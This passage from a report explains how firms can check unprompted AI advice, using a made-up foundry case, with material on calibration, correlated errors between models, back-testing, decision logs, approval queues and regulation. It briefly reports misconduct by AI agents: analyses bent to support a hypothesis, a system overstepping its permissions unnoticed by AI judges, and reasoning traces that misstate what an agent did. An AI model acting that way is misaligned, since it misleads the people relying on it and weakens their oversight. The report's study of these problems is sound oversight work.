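The 40 further questions provide better evidence about correctness. For 30 of them, the specialists had said which option was better. Whenever a model got more than No Warrant on one of these 30, it had recommended the specialists' option. This is encouraging, but these questions were all designed to have a better option, and people who knew the subject had written or checked each one.

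Rewording the question was more useful than repeating it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of reversals among the ten repeats was almost unrelated to human agreement. Adding the rewordings clearly improved predictions of human agreement for six of the seven models, and adding the narrower questions did so for four. Adding the wider questions made no clear difference for any model, but they changed the category of only a few recommendations, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A manager with time for only one step would therefore do better to swap the options or ask which is worse.

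### Asking the system how sure it is

A model's stated confidence can be misleading, though asking for a percentage is much quicker than running the other checks. Vardi and Sedoc also collected these percentages. One of their questions was whether a musician should fill a 100-seat room or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, which depends on whether the artist wants a full room or a bigger audience. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both said they were 100 percent confident, yet both reversed their answers when the question was repeated and again when it was reworded. GPT-5.6 Sol was 95 percent confident and failed the rewording step. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45 percent confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer got Strong Warrant.

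These are single cases, though. For five of the seven models, the certificate clearly improved predictions of human agreement over stated confidence alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, stated confidence explained 20 percent of the variation and the certificate added only 3 percentage points, which could be chance. So for the most capable model tested, asking one extra question was nearly as informative as asking 30.

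On short questions, the best models are fairly good at judging how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says "25 percent" would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will make confidence estimates more accurate.

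A model's confidence is least reliable on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34 percent confident, but their true chance of being right was below 10 percent. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions.

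Supplier advice is closer to the hard end and takes many steps to produce. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested multi-step work with 100 programming tasks. After an agent finished each task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct |
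|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The bigger problem is that the estimates were about as high for failed work as for good work, so the manager can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Asking the reviewer to look for faults before giving a number reduced the share of failed tasks that it rated at 70 percent or more from 72 to 45 percent. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. The other two models seemed to get better at telling good work from bad, but with 100 tasks that could be chance. The manager can still try asking "What is wrong with this recommendation?", since it takes no longer than asking "Are you sure?"

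### The same wrong answer every time

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures it for each task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, so the paper measures other things separately, such as whether the agent's confidence predicts its success.

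*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models repeat the same mistake. It tested older Qwen and Llama models on factual questions and sampled 15 more answers whenever the first was wrong. Larger models made fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but they repeated the same mistake in every sample about as often as small models did, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement between samples detected the varying mistakes well but did about as well as chance on the repeated ones, which is true almost by definition because the study selected those mistakes for being consistent. The trend with size is more worrying, since it suggests that as models improve, repeated sampling will miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

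Agreement among answers is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this by drawing the same data as a chart in eight styles and asking a model the same question about each. Suppose a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over L alternatives. If the most common answer is wrong, it can't make up more than 1/L of all the answers, because the other wrong answers would be just as common. With three wrong alternatives, any answer given more than a third of the time must therefore be right. With only one, the threshold is 100 percent, so even unanimous agreement doesn't prove the answer is right.

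A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so a model could answer "move" in all 30 queries about Corvane and be wrong every time. Agreement can still make the advice more likely to be right, as the specialists' questions suggest, but it can't prove it right.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a stubborn model could get Strong Warrant for everything it recommends, and they suggest that firms test for this before using one. They also note that the certificate tries only a few of the possible circumstances, and leaving some out can only make the advice look better supported than it is. In the Corvane case, somebody would have to think of "a manufacturer whose warehouse logs deliveries on the day of inspection". Nothing would prompt the model that writes the variations to include that, so the false warning might well get Strong Warrant.

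### When the system wrote the question

The certificate starts from a question that a person has written. In the Corvane case, the system chose the supplier and decided that the late entries were about the foundry's health before giving advice. Testing only the finished question doesn't check those first two decisions.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate set in advance. The agents still chose how to clean the data and which factors to adjust for, and they often reached opposite conclusions. An AI auditor judged 67 percent of the analyses valid, but even these disagreed. Agents told to look for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible.

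Those instructions were extreme, and some openly encouraged an agent to keep trying analyses until one worked. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible mattered much less. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also found that agents given opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. An instruction to look out for risks to production is a mild push in one direction. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two agents could disagree even with identical instructions, and recommends running an analysis many times.

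A certificate for unprompted advice would have to vary the question as well as the answer. The reasoning below about how to do that is the author's own, and Vardi and Sedoc neither propose nor test it.

The first step would be to repeat the whole search, starting from the company's records and the general instruction. Suppose the pump maker does this 20 times, and Corvane comes up in 14 runs. Eight of those focus on whether the foundry is failing and recommend moving orders. Four focus on whether the pump maker has been ordering more than Corvane agreed to make, and two on how the warehouse logs deliveries. If somebody types in the finished question instead, the system recommends moving orders ten times out of ten, compared with eight of the 20 runs that started from the records.

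Rewording would mean making changes that shouldn't affect what the system detects, such as reordering the files, renaming the suppliers, or writing "threats to supply" instead of "risks to production". Narrowing would mean assuming each possible explanation in turn. If the system recommends moving orders on the assumption that Corvane is short of cash, but not on the assumption that the warehouse has changed its records, the advice has Conditional Warrant at best, and the manager has to find out which explanation is true.

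Widening would mean giving the system more evidence, such as documents three links away from Corvane instead of two. In the original certificate, a reversal at this step only limits how far the manager can generalise. Here a reversal should count against the advice itself, because the extra documents are about the same decision.

A low count in the first step wouldn't show that the warning is false, because a bankruptcy can be real even if only two runs in 20 mention it. The count shows how much chance affected whether the warning appeared, which the manager can't tell from a single message.

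This version would also miss explanations that nobody thinks of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, about a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit. Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting decision-makers add their own variations, and someone from the warehouse would be good to ask.

### Opening the sources and recomputing the figures

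The manager can do two simpler checks herself. She can open the sources to see whether any document is invented or doesn't support the claim beside it, as in the tests of explanations described earlier. She can also recompute the figures, which can reveal wrong arithmetic, a missing month or a delay counted twice.

For Corvane, both checks would probably pass, because the delivery log exists and the average gap in it really is six days. The checks might still help by accident, because someone who opens the log may notice that the column is headed "date inspected", which a manager can't see from the six-day figure alone.

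### A second model

A second model's agreement is limited evidence that a recommendation is right, because capable models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two AI responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

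Suppose two models are each right 92 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.6 percent of cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 4.8 percent. The second model would then catch only about 40 percent of the first one's errors, and when the two agreed, they would be wrong about 5 percent of the time.

More models don't help as much as one might hope. Hossain and colleagues convert a group of n models with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

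effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent models. The researchers also asked five smaller models for two verdicts each, using different prompts. The ten verdicts' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the verdicts were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing capable models from different companies made little difference, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Capable models shared far fewer errors with weaker ones, but adding weaker models to the three capable ones doesn't necessarily make the majority verdict more accurate.

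Other tests also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

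However, some evidence suggests that a second model can catch mistakes the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake in only 9.6 percent of cases. Their questions had many possible wrong answers, so two models could easily be wrong in different ways. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains agreement between models similarly. Agreement is a good sign when wrong answers tend to differ, but there are always some cases where all the models give the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those. A choice between "move" and "leave" has only one wrong answer, so any models that get it wrong will agree.

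A second model is most useful if it does a different job from the first. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether the work would succeed. They agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. When the researchers told them to look for faults, they agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. The pump maker could give the second model the records without the recommendation and ask what else might explain the late entries. It shouldn't rely on that model to judge whether the system overstepped its permissions, because the AI judges in Proactivity-Gym mostly overlooked such violations.

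### An expert who has not seen the advice

A person with separate knowledge can catch mistakes that every model reading the same records would make. The manager should ask for this person's view before mentioning the recommendation, because people shift their judgements towards what they see first. Something similar may happen to AI reviewers. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, all three models were slightly better at predicting success before they saw the finished work than after, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model raised its estimate of the chance of success from 45 to 82 percent after seeing a plausible-looking solution that later failed.

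So the manager should ask the foreman, "When did Corvane's last six loads arrive?" rather than, "The system says Corvane is late. Do you agree?" He can answer the first question from what he saw, and his answer would reveal the mistake in a minute.

To check the decision itself, she could give another buyer the facts about both foundries and ask what he would do. If he also says "move", that is stronger evidence than a second model's agreement, unless all his facts come from the same file. But one expert can be wrong, or have an old grudge against Corvane. He also can't tell whether the system asked the right question if that question is all she gives him, so she should first ask him what he would want to know.

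| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Some weak answers, if the model is well calibrated | Confident mistakes, especially on hard questions |
| Reliance certificate | Advice that depends on chance, wording or an unstated condition | The same mistake every time; a badly chosen question |
| Opening the sources | Invented documents and unsupported claims | Documents that the system left out |
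| Recomputing the figures | Wrong arithmetic and missing entries | Correct arithmetic on misleading data |
| Second model | Mistakes particular to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Expert who has not seen the advice | Wrong data and missing local knowledge | The expert's own blind spots |

### Matching the checks to the decision

Doing all of this for every message would use up the time the system is supposed to save. Vardi and Sedoc say that the same certificate may be enough for a small, easily reversed decision but not for a large or lasting one, and that the resources needed for checking also matter. They don't say which checks to do first, so the rest of this section gives the author's own reasoning, using the pump maker's figures.

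A check is worth doing when

chance the advice is wrong × share of such errors the check catches × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

Tarn charges £70,000 extra to take 40 percent of the orders at short notice. If there is an even chance that the warning is false, and a call to the foreman would expose half of all false warnings, the call saves £17,500 on average for a few minutes' work. If the system had only suggested phoning Corvane, a mistake would waste 15 minutes, and she might as well phone without checking first. The formula leaves out the harm done when a check wrongly rejects good advice, which is a reason to be careful with reviewers who have been told to find faults.

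| Decision | Example | Checks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to reverse | Phone Corvane about its deliveries | None, or a quick look at the main source |
| Low stakes, hard to reverse | Send Corvane a formal complaint | Open the sources; ask somebody with first-hand knowledge |
| High stakes, easy to reverse | Reserve capacity at Tarn with a right to cancel | The same two checks; recompute the figures; reword the question |
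| High stakes, hard to reverse | Move 40 percent of the orders | All of these; then the full certificate, a second model that looks for other explanations, and an expert who has not seen the advice |

The easy checks come first because they can make the others unnecessary. There is no point in running 30 queries about a late foundry if the foreman says the trucks came on time. The certificate should also come after the facts have been corrected. Otherwise, it tests how stable the model's advice is when that advice is based on the wrong dates.

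The table omits the system's stated confidence because managers should use it only to add checks. A manager has a reason to look harder when the stated confidence is 55 percent, but she should still do all the checks the decision calls for when it is 95 percent.

If she can't finish the checks by Thursday, she could move fewer orders instead of skipping any. Moving 20 percent of the orders would cost £25,000 instead of £70,000 and leave Corvane with more of its business while she finds out when the trucks really arrived.

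## Checks on the whole system over time

The purchasing manager can check the message about Corvane, but somebody else at the pump maker has to decide whether the system should be sending messages. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in such decisions about what they need to trust AI agents' decisions. Of these executives, 80.2 percent rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent gave those ratings to audit trails of an agent's logic and sources. Human oversight of high-impact decisions was rated "highly critical" by 40 percent, but the paper doesn't give the share who rated it "critical", so that figure can't be compared with the other two.

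Elsayed and Jones also interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies that are adopting agents quickly. One worry was that an agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it. If the pump maker's finance director set up the supplier system, its message to the purchasing manager could quote a credit report she isn't allowed to see.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers found the 370 executives, how many others declined, or when they asked them. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. Not knowing who answered is a bigger problem than the margin of error, which would be about 4 points even for a random sample of 370 people.

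The executives rated how much they wanted each check, but nobody measured whether the checks work. Someone who expects to be blamed for a mistake might want an audit trail even if it doesn't prevent mistakes. A policy block could stop the system from cutting Corvane's order without permission, but it wouldn't stop the Monday message, because sending a wrong recommendation doesn't break any rule.

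### Testing on the past

Back-testing means running a system on old records and comparing its advice with what happened next. The pump maker could load its records as they stood on 1 March 2024, collect the system's warnings, move forward a week and repeat. Once it had covered a year of records, it could compare the warnings with the suppliers that failed.

This only works if the system has no access to information from after the test date, which can leak in easily. Suppose a foundry closed in June 2024 and a clerk then marked it "in administration". If the firm tests the system as of March 2024 but uses today's supplier file, the system will find that label and seem to have predicted the closure. The firm needs copies of its records saved at the time, or a history of changes that lets it rebuild them.

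A language model may already know about the closure, because its training text may include news about it. Removing the foundry's name doesn't help much if the file still describes the only foundry in a small town. The firm can test for this by giving the model a list of suppliers, without any company records, and asking which ones failed. If it does much better than chance, the back-test is partly measuring what the model remembers. Using only events from after the model's training text ends is safer, but may leave just a few months and a handful of failures. If the system caught 16 of 20 earlier failures but only 5 of 12 later ones, memory would be a likely reason, though with so few cases the difference could also be chance.

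Developers can also let knowledge of the future leak into a test. If they know that four suppliers failed in 2024 and keep adjusting the instructions until the system catches all four, those catches are little evidence that the system works. They should set aside data from a later period and test the system on it only once. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other US bank regulators, lists this "out-of-time" testing among the ways to check a model.

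Even a clean back-test covers only part of what a proactive agent does. In a replay of 2024 data, the system can't ask warehouse staff a question and get an answer. The recorded outcomes also depend on what managers did at the time, such as paying a struggling foundry early.

### Running in silence

Silent running is closer to real use. The system makes recommendations from live data, but nobody who could act on them sees them. Data about later events can't leak into the recommendations because those events haven't happened yet, and the recommendations can't cause the outcomes they predict.

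At the end of the silent trial, the pump maker knows how many messages its managers would have received each week and how many of those were right. It can also find out how many would have told the managers something new. The purchasing manager could write down every Friday which suppliers worry her, and somebody could compare her list with the unsent warnings. This is worth checking because warnings can repeat what people already know. Epic's sepsis model, for example, flagged few patients whom doctors weren't already treating.

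The main drawback of a silent run is the time it takes. Late deliveries show up within weeks, but it might take nine months to learn whether a foundry was really short of cash. A six-week silent run would therefore test the number of messages and the facts in them, but barely test the financial warnings. It also can't show what managers would do with the advice.

Someone has to read the warnings withheld for the test in case one is urgent. If the system detects that a batch of housings may crack under pressure, the firm can't hold back that warning to keep the test clean. A person outside purchasing could release urgent warnings and record which ones they released.

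### What a decision log should contain

A decision log is a stored record of the data, steps, sources and versions behind a recommendation, and of what people did with it. For the Corvane message it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Corvane | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and permissions | "Look out for risks to production"; may read purchasing records, may not place orders | Checking whether the system overstepped |
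| Versions | Model, standing instructions and alert rules in use that Sunday | Repeating the run later |
| Records opened | Delivery log, payment request, March email, each saved as it stood | Finding out what the system missed |
| Cases and questions considered | 300 suppliers compared; other explanations tried and dropped | Judging how surprising the pattern is |
| Calculation and alternatives | Average gap of six days; whether it compared 20 percent with 40 | Testing the reasons in the message |
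| Message and recipient | Exact text, score of 0.88, time sent | Knowing what the manager saw |
| Response | What she decided, when, and why | Studying overrides |
| Outcome | Whether deliveries slipped by more than five days next quarter | Measuring precision |

The last two fields are the easiest to leave out because people have to fill them in. Without them, a reader can tell from the log how the system worked but not whether it was any good.

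Some of the experts whom Elsayed and Jones consulted value an agent's decision trace, including its chain of thought and use of tools, more than a plain record of inputs and outputs. They say traces help people find faults because they show the steps the agent took to reach its decision. However, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain what an agent did. A software log of the records the agent opened is therefore more reliable evidence than the reasoning around it.

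IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of a failure. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's collection of case studies, keeps a tamper-proof log of each step its payroll agent takes, including actions that the software blocked. A tamper-proof log can still contain errors, as the pump maker's delivery log would if its inspection dates were preserved in place of delivery dates.

A log is very useful for correcting the effects of an error after the firm finds it. Suppose someone notices in October that warehouse staff have mistakenly been entering inspection dates in one field since the spring. The firm can search the log for every recommendation that used that field, see which decisions followed, and tell the people who made them. Without the log, it would fix the dates but never learn how many suppliers it had treated unfairly.

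### Withholding some advice at random

Precision measures whether the advice was right. To learn whether it helped, the firm has to see what happens without it, most reliably by withholding a few recommendations at random.

Suppose the pump maker's system produces 1,000 recommendations in a year. A program picks 100 of them at random and files them unsent. Three months after each one, a buyer who doesn't know which were sent judges whether things turned out well, for instance whether production lost no time and the firm paid for no needless changes. The outcome is good in 558 of the 900 cases where managers saw the advice (62 percent) and in 50 of the 100 where they didn't (50 percent). The estimated gain is 12 points, with a margin of error of

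1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 900 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.103

or about 10 points. The 95 percent interval, a range built so that it would contain the true gain in about 95 of 100 such trials, therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. The advice probably helps, but it could be helping a lot or hardly at all.

About nine tenths of that uncertainty comes from the small withheld group. If the firm withheld 500 recommendations and saw the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 18 points. But if the true gain is 12 points, the firm would lose 60 good outcomes by withholding 500 recommendations, instead of 12.

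The result depends on how managers use the advice. If they ignored every message, the gain would be zero even if every message was right. The result is also an average, so warnings about deliveries might help while warnings about finances do harm. Measuring each kind separately, with only 50 withheld cases of each, would increase the margin of error to about 15 points.

The draw should be by supplier, so that a manager doesn't receive one message about Corvane while the system withholds another. Managers who know about the trial may start checking more suppliers themselves, which would be good for the firm but would make the advice look less useful than it is.

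The firm should never withhold advice when somebody could get hurt, as with the cracking housings, when the law or a contract requires the firm to act on what it knows, or when one missed warning could ruin the company. A wealth manager also shouldn't hold back a warning about a client's savings for an experiment the client never agreed to. The firm has to remove such cases before the draw, so the trial doesn't measure whether advice helps in them. Withholding advice is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps, as with a scan that is right 15 percent of the time.

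A gentler design is to introduce the system in one department after another, in random order, and compare the departments that have it with those still waiting. If the system sends only alerts above a certain score, as Kumar's design does, another is to compare cases just above that score with cases just below it. This withholds no additional alerts, but it measures only the value of borderline ones.

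### Looking for what the system missed

These checks don't find problems the system never flagged. To find those, the firm has to have people investigate a random sample of the cases that produced no message.

Suppose the pump maker samples 300 such cases and none is a real problem. If a share p of all unraised cases were real problems, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the true share is probably below that. The rule of three approximates this upper 95 percent limit as 3 / n after n cases with no problem. If one of the 300 had been a real problem, the limit would be about 1.6 percent.

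Whether a missed rate below 1 percent is good depends on how rare the problem is. In the earlier scan, only 1 percent of all cases were bad. One percent of the 9,415 cases it didn't flag would be 94 missed problems, more than the 90 it found. The scan actually missed 10, and a sample of 300 unflagged cases would contain none of them about 72 percent of the time. With the stricter filter, which missed 42, the sample would still contain none about 28 percent of the time. So 300 cases are enough to detect a system that misses large numbers of problems, but not to distinguish a recall of 90 percent from one of 58 percent.

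To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the firm would need 3,000 clean cases, which at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, compared with 75 hours for 300. It would do better to take extra cases from places where misses are likely, such as suppliers whose invoices arrive on paper. It should also check whether the system had raised the cause of each production stoppage, which takes little work but finds only the problems that became visible. The investigators need better evidence than the system's own records, because they will repeat Corvane's mistakes if they judge it by the delivery log.

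### Why acceptance is a poor measure

A firm that does none of this will still have one number, the share of recommendations its managers accept, because the software collects it for free. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right | 60% | 80% |
| Right advice that managers accept | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice that managers accept | 90% | 25% |
| Overall acceptance | 90% | 73% |
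| Right advice accepted or wrong advice rejected | 58% | 83% |

System A has the higher acceptance rate but is worse in every important way. If its managers could get 60 percent of decisions right on their own, they would get more right with the system switched off. A vendor whose pay depended on the acceptance rate would still have a financial incentive to prefer System A.

IMDA interprets the number the opposite way and suggests that a low override rate or very quick reviews may be signs of rubber-stamping. I think that is the better interpretation, but these signs are only reasons to look closer. A manager may approve something in ten seconds because she already knew about it. If the firm set a minimum number of overrides, people would override recommendations just to meet it. The firm could instead add a dozen recommendations it knows to be wrong to the queue each quarter, count how many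 of them managers approve, and cancel those before anyone acts on them.

### When the approval queue is too long

A person who has to approve everything may not have time to check it properly, though many firms hope this approval will make a system safe. Suppose the scan runs monthly, all 585 flags need the purchasing manager's approval, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take 97.5 hours a month. If she has 20 hours, she can review 120 flags properly and leave 465 unreviewed, or she can give each one about two minutes. Two minutes is enough to read the message but not to phone the loading dock. Alert fatigue will make these short reviews less useful over time.

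The control still exists on paper, with an approver's name and a time beside every recommendation, so the firm may well feel safer than it did with no approval step.

The same arithmetic applies to drafting work. In one of IMDA's cases, a tool from Cyber Sierra fills in security questionnaires with hundreds of questions, cutting a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. If a questionnaire had 300 answers and somebody checked each for two minutes, the checking would take 10 hours, 40 times as long as the writing. The tool would still save a lot of work, but the 15 minutes doesn't include the time needed to check that the answers are right.

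The firm therefore has to start from the hours available for review and require approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without asking but needs approval to change them or use the network, though users can loosen these rules for low-risk projects. The pump maker could let its system prepare comparisons without approval and require it only for moving orders, which might mean ten reviews a month instead of 585.

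It also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. IMDA advises against going ahead with the action if the reviewers can't be reached. For Corvane, Thursday's order would then go out unchanged. That is the right default here, unless Corvane were about to close.

### Watching for drift

A system that passed every test in January can be wrong by June even if nobody has changed it. Drift is a change in the data, the world or the system that makes old test results a poor guide to current performance.

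The pump maker's drift began when the warehouse changed its paperwork in the spring. Most checks on the Corvane message alone would miss this, but a check on the whole system could catch it because the change would affect other suppliers as well. A weekly chart of recorded delays for all suppliers might show most of them getting later at the same time, which would suggest a problem with the records, since hundreds of firms rarely decline together. The chart would work less well if castings took much longer to inspect than other parts, because the recorded delays would then grow mainly for the foundries.

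Besides charting the system's inputs this way, the firm can track how many warnings it produces. If the firm normally gets about 50 a month and they arise independently, the count will usually stay between about 36 and 64. A month with 75 is worth investigating, though the cause may be harmless, because real warnings tend to come in clusters, for instance when a port closes.

Outcomes are the best evidence of drift, but they arrive late and in small numbers. Last year 40 of the pump maker's 50 warnings were right. If only 8 of the next 15 are right, something has probably changed, because a system that was still 80 percent reliable would do that badly or worse about 2 percent of the time. If 11 of the 15 are right, the firm has learned almost nothing, because an unchanged system would do that badly or worse about 35 percent of the time.

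The vendor may also replace the underlying language model. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, and suggests a lighter review for small changes to the instructions than for a new model. I'd be careful with that distinction, because Karvonen and colleagues found that a few words in a standing instruction can change the advice. A better rule is to keep a fixed set of old cases, including the Corvane one, and rerun them after every change. If the advice changes on many of them, the firm needs the full review. It could also repeat the reliance certificate for a few important recommendations.

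The comparison needs old cases with known answers, which the decision log can supply. But the set of cases has to change over time, or developers will end up with a system that works well for the suppliers of 2026 but not for later ones.

### Letting the system do more

If the results are good, the firm can let the system go from preparing material to making suggestions, and later perhaps to acting. It should decide this separately for each kind of advice. The pump maker might let its system do more about late deliveries, where 38 of 40 warnings were right, but not about finances, where only 2 of 10 were.

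In the earlier example, the system had to be right at least 87 percent of the time to move orders by itself. Being right 38 times out of 40 is 95 percent, but with so short a record, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 83 percent. With 95 out of 100, the low end would be about 89 percent, and the firm could start to consider letting the system move orders. It would also have to test the move itself as well as the warning.

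A system's record at the "suggest" level is only partial evidence of how it will perform at "execute", because managers may have improved the outcomes by quietly dropping bad suggestions. For the first months that the system acts alone, the firm could limit it to small orders that the firm can cancel, and agree beforehand on what would move it back a level.

Dayos, a software company in IMDA's collection, decides how much its agent can do alone by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether it can be undone, and whether a person can realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and somebody audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year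 in licences but gives no error rates. The agent also works on requests from staff, so nobody has to judge whether the problem was worth raising.

Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, is expanding access to its coding agents one group at a time. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech is now extending access to other agencies, and then to contractors. The early phase revealed practical problems, including too many requests for approval.

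OCBC, a Singapore bank, has been more cautious. Its private bank uses agents to help document where clients' wealth comes from, but the agents can't start anything themselves, and people make every decision. Because the agents give no unprompted advice, OCBC avoids most of the difficulties that come with it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on these matters, but most of its relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and most of those duties aren't in force yet. Article 13 requires makers of such systems to give the firms that use them enough information to interpret the output. *Article 14*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also requires the systems to allow human oversight. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias,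 and override or stop it. A firm would still have to calculate whether its approval queue leaves reviewers enough time, since being aware of automation bias doesn't give them more than two minutes per flag.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask a firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it based on a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If it simply passes on the system's own account, the explanation could be clear and meaningful but misrepresent how the system reached its output.

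The list of high-risk uses covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, though not every system in those fields counts. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 14, so its date may not have moved with theirs. But it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much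 anyone could claim under it before December 2027.

Choosing between two foundries isn't on the list. The system also wouldn't count as a safety component of a product just because it helps a factory run, since the same recitals exclude systems meant only for purposes such as efficiency and automation. If the pump maker operated in the EU, the main duty in the amended Act that clearly applied to its supplier advice would be a general duty to support its staff in learning about AI.

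In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the other two bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new version covers much of what this section describes, including validation before first use, comparison with outcomes, monitoring, and challenge by experts with enough independence and standing to change things. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI.

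For a US bank with a system like the Bank of Montreal's, the guidance would therefore cover the statistical model that predicts which clients will leave, but not the language-model agent that suggests what to do about it. It also excludes simple fixed rules like Kumar's. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded tools, and that the regulators were planning to ask for information about them.

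Singapore's framework is the only one of these written for agents, and it applies to any kind of business. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance, so a firm can ignore it. The framework also describes agents as working towards a goal that a user has set. Most of its advice is about preventing wrong or unauthorised actions, and much less of it is about agents that work on the wrong question.

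| Advice | EU high-risk rules | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Move orders from Corvane to Tarn | No | No |
| Phone a bank client who may leave | Probably not | The statistical prediction, but not the agent |
| Refuse a person a loan | Yes, from December 2027 | The statistical prediction, but not the agent |
| Dismiss a warehouse inspector | Yes, from December 2027 | No |

The last row could matter to the pump maker sooner than it expects. A system told generally to look out for risks to production chooses which subjects to raise. If it found that slow inspections explained the delivery figures, it might recommend replacing the inspector. A system that had been advising on a foundry would then be advising on somebody's job, though nobody at the firm had decided to use AI for that. The firm can prevent this by keeping the system out of personnel matters from the start, with access controls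 and a block on messages about them. This is at least one good use for the policy blocks that the executives wanted.
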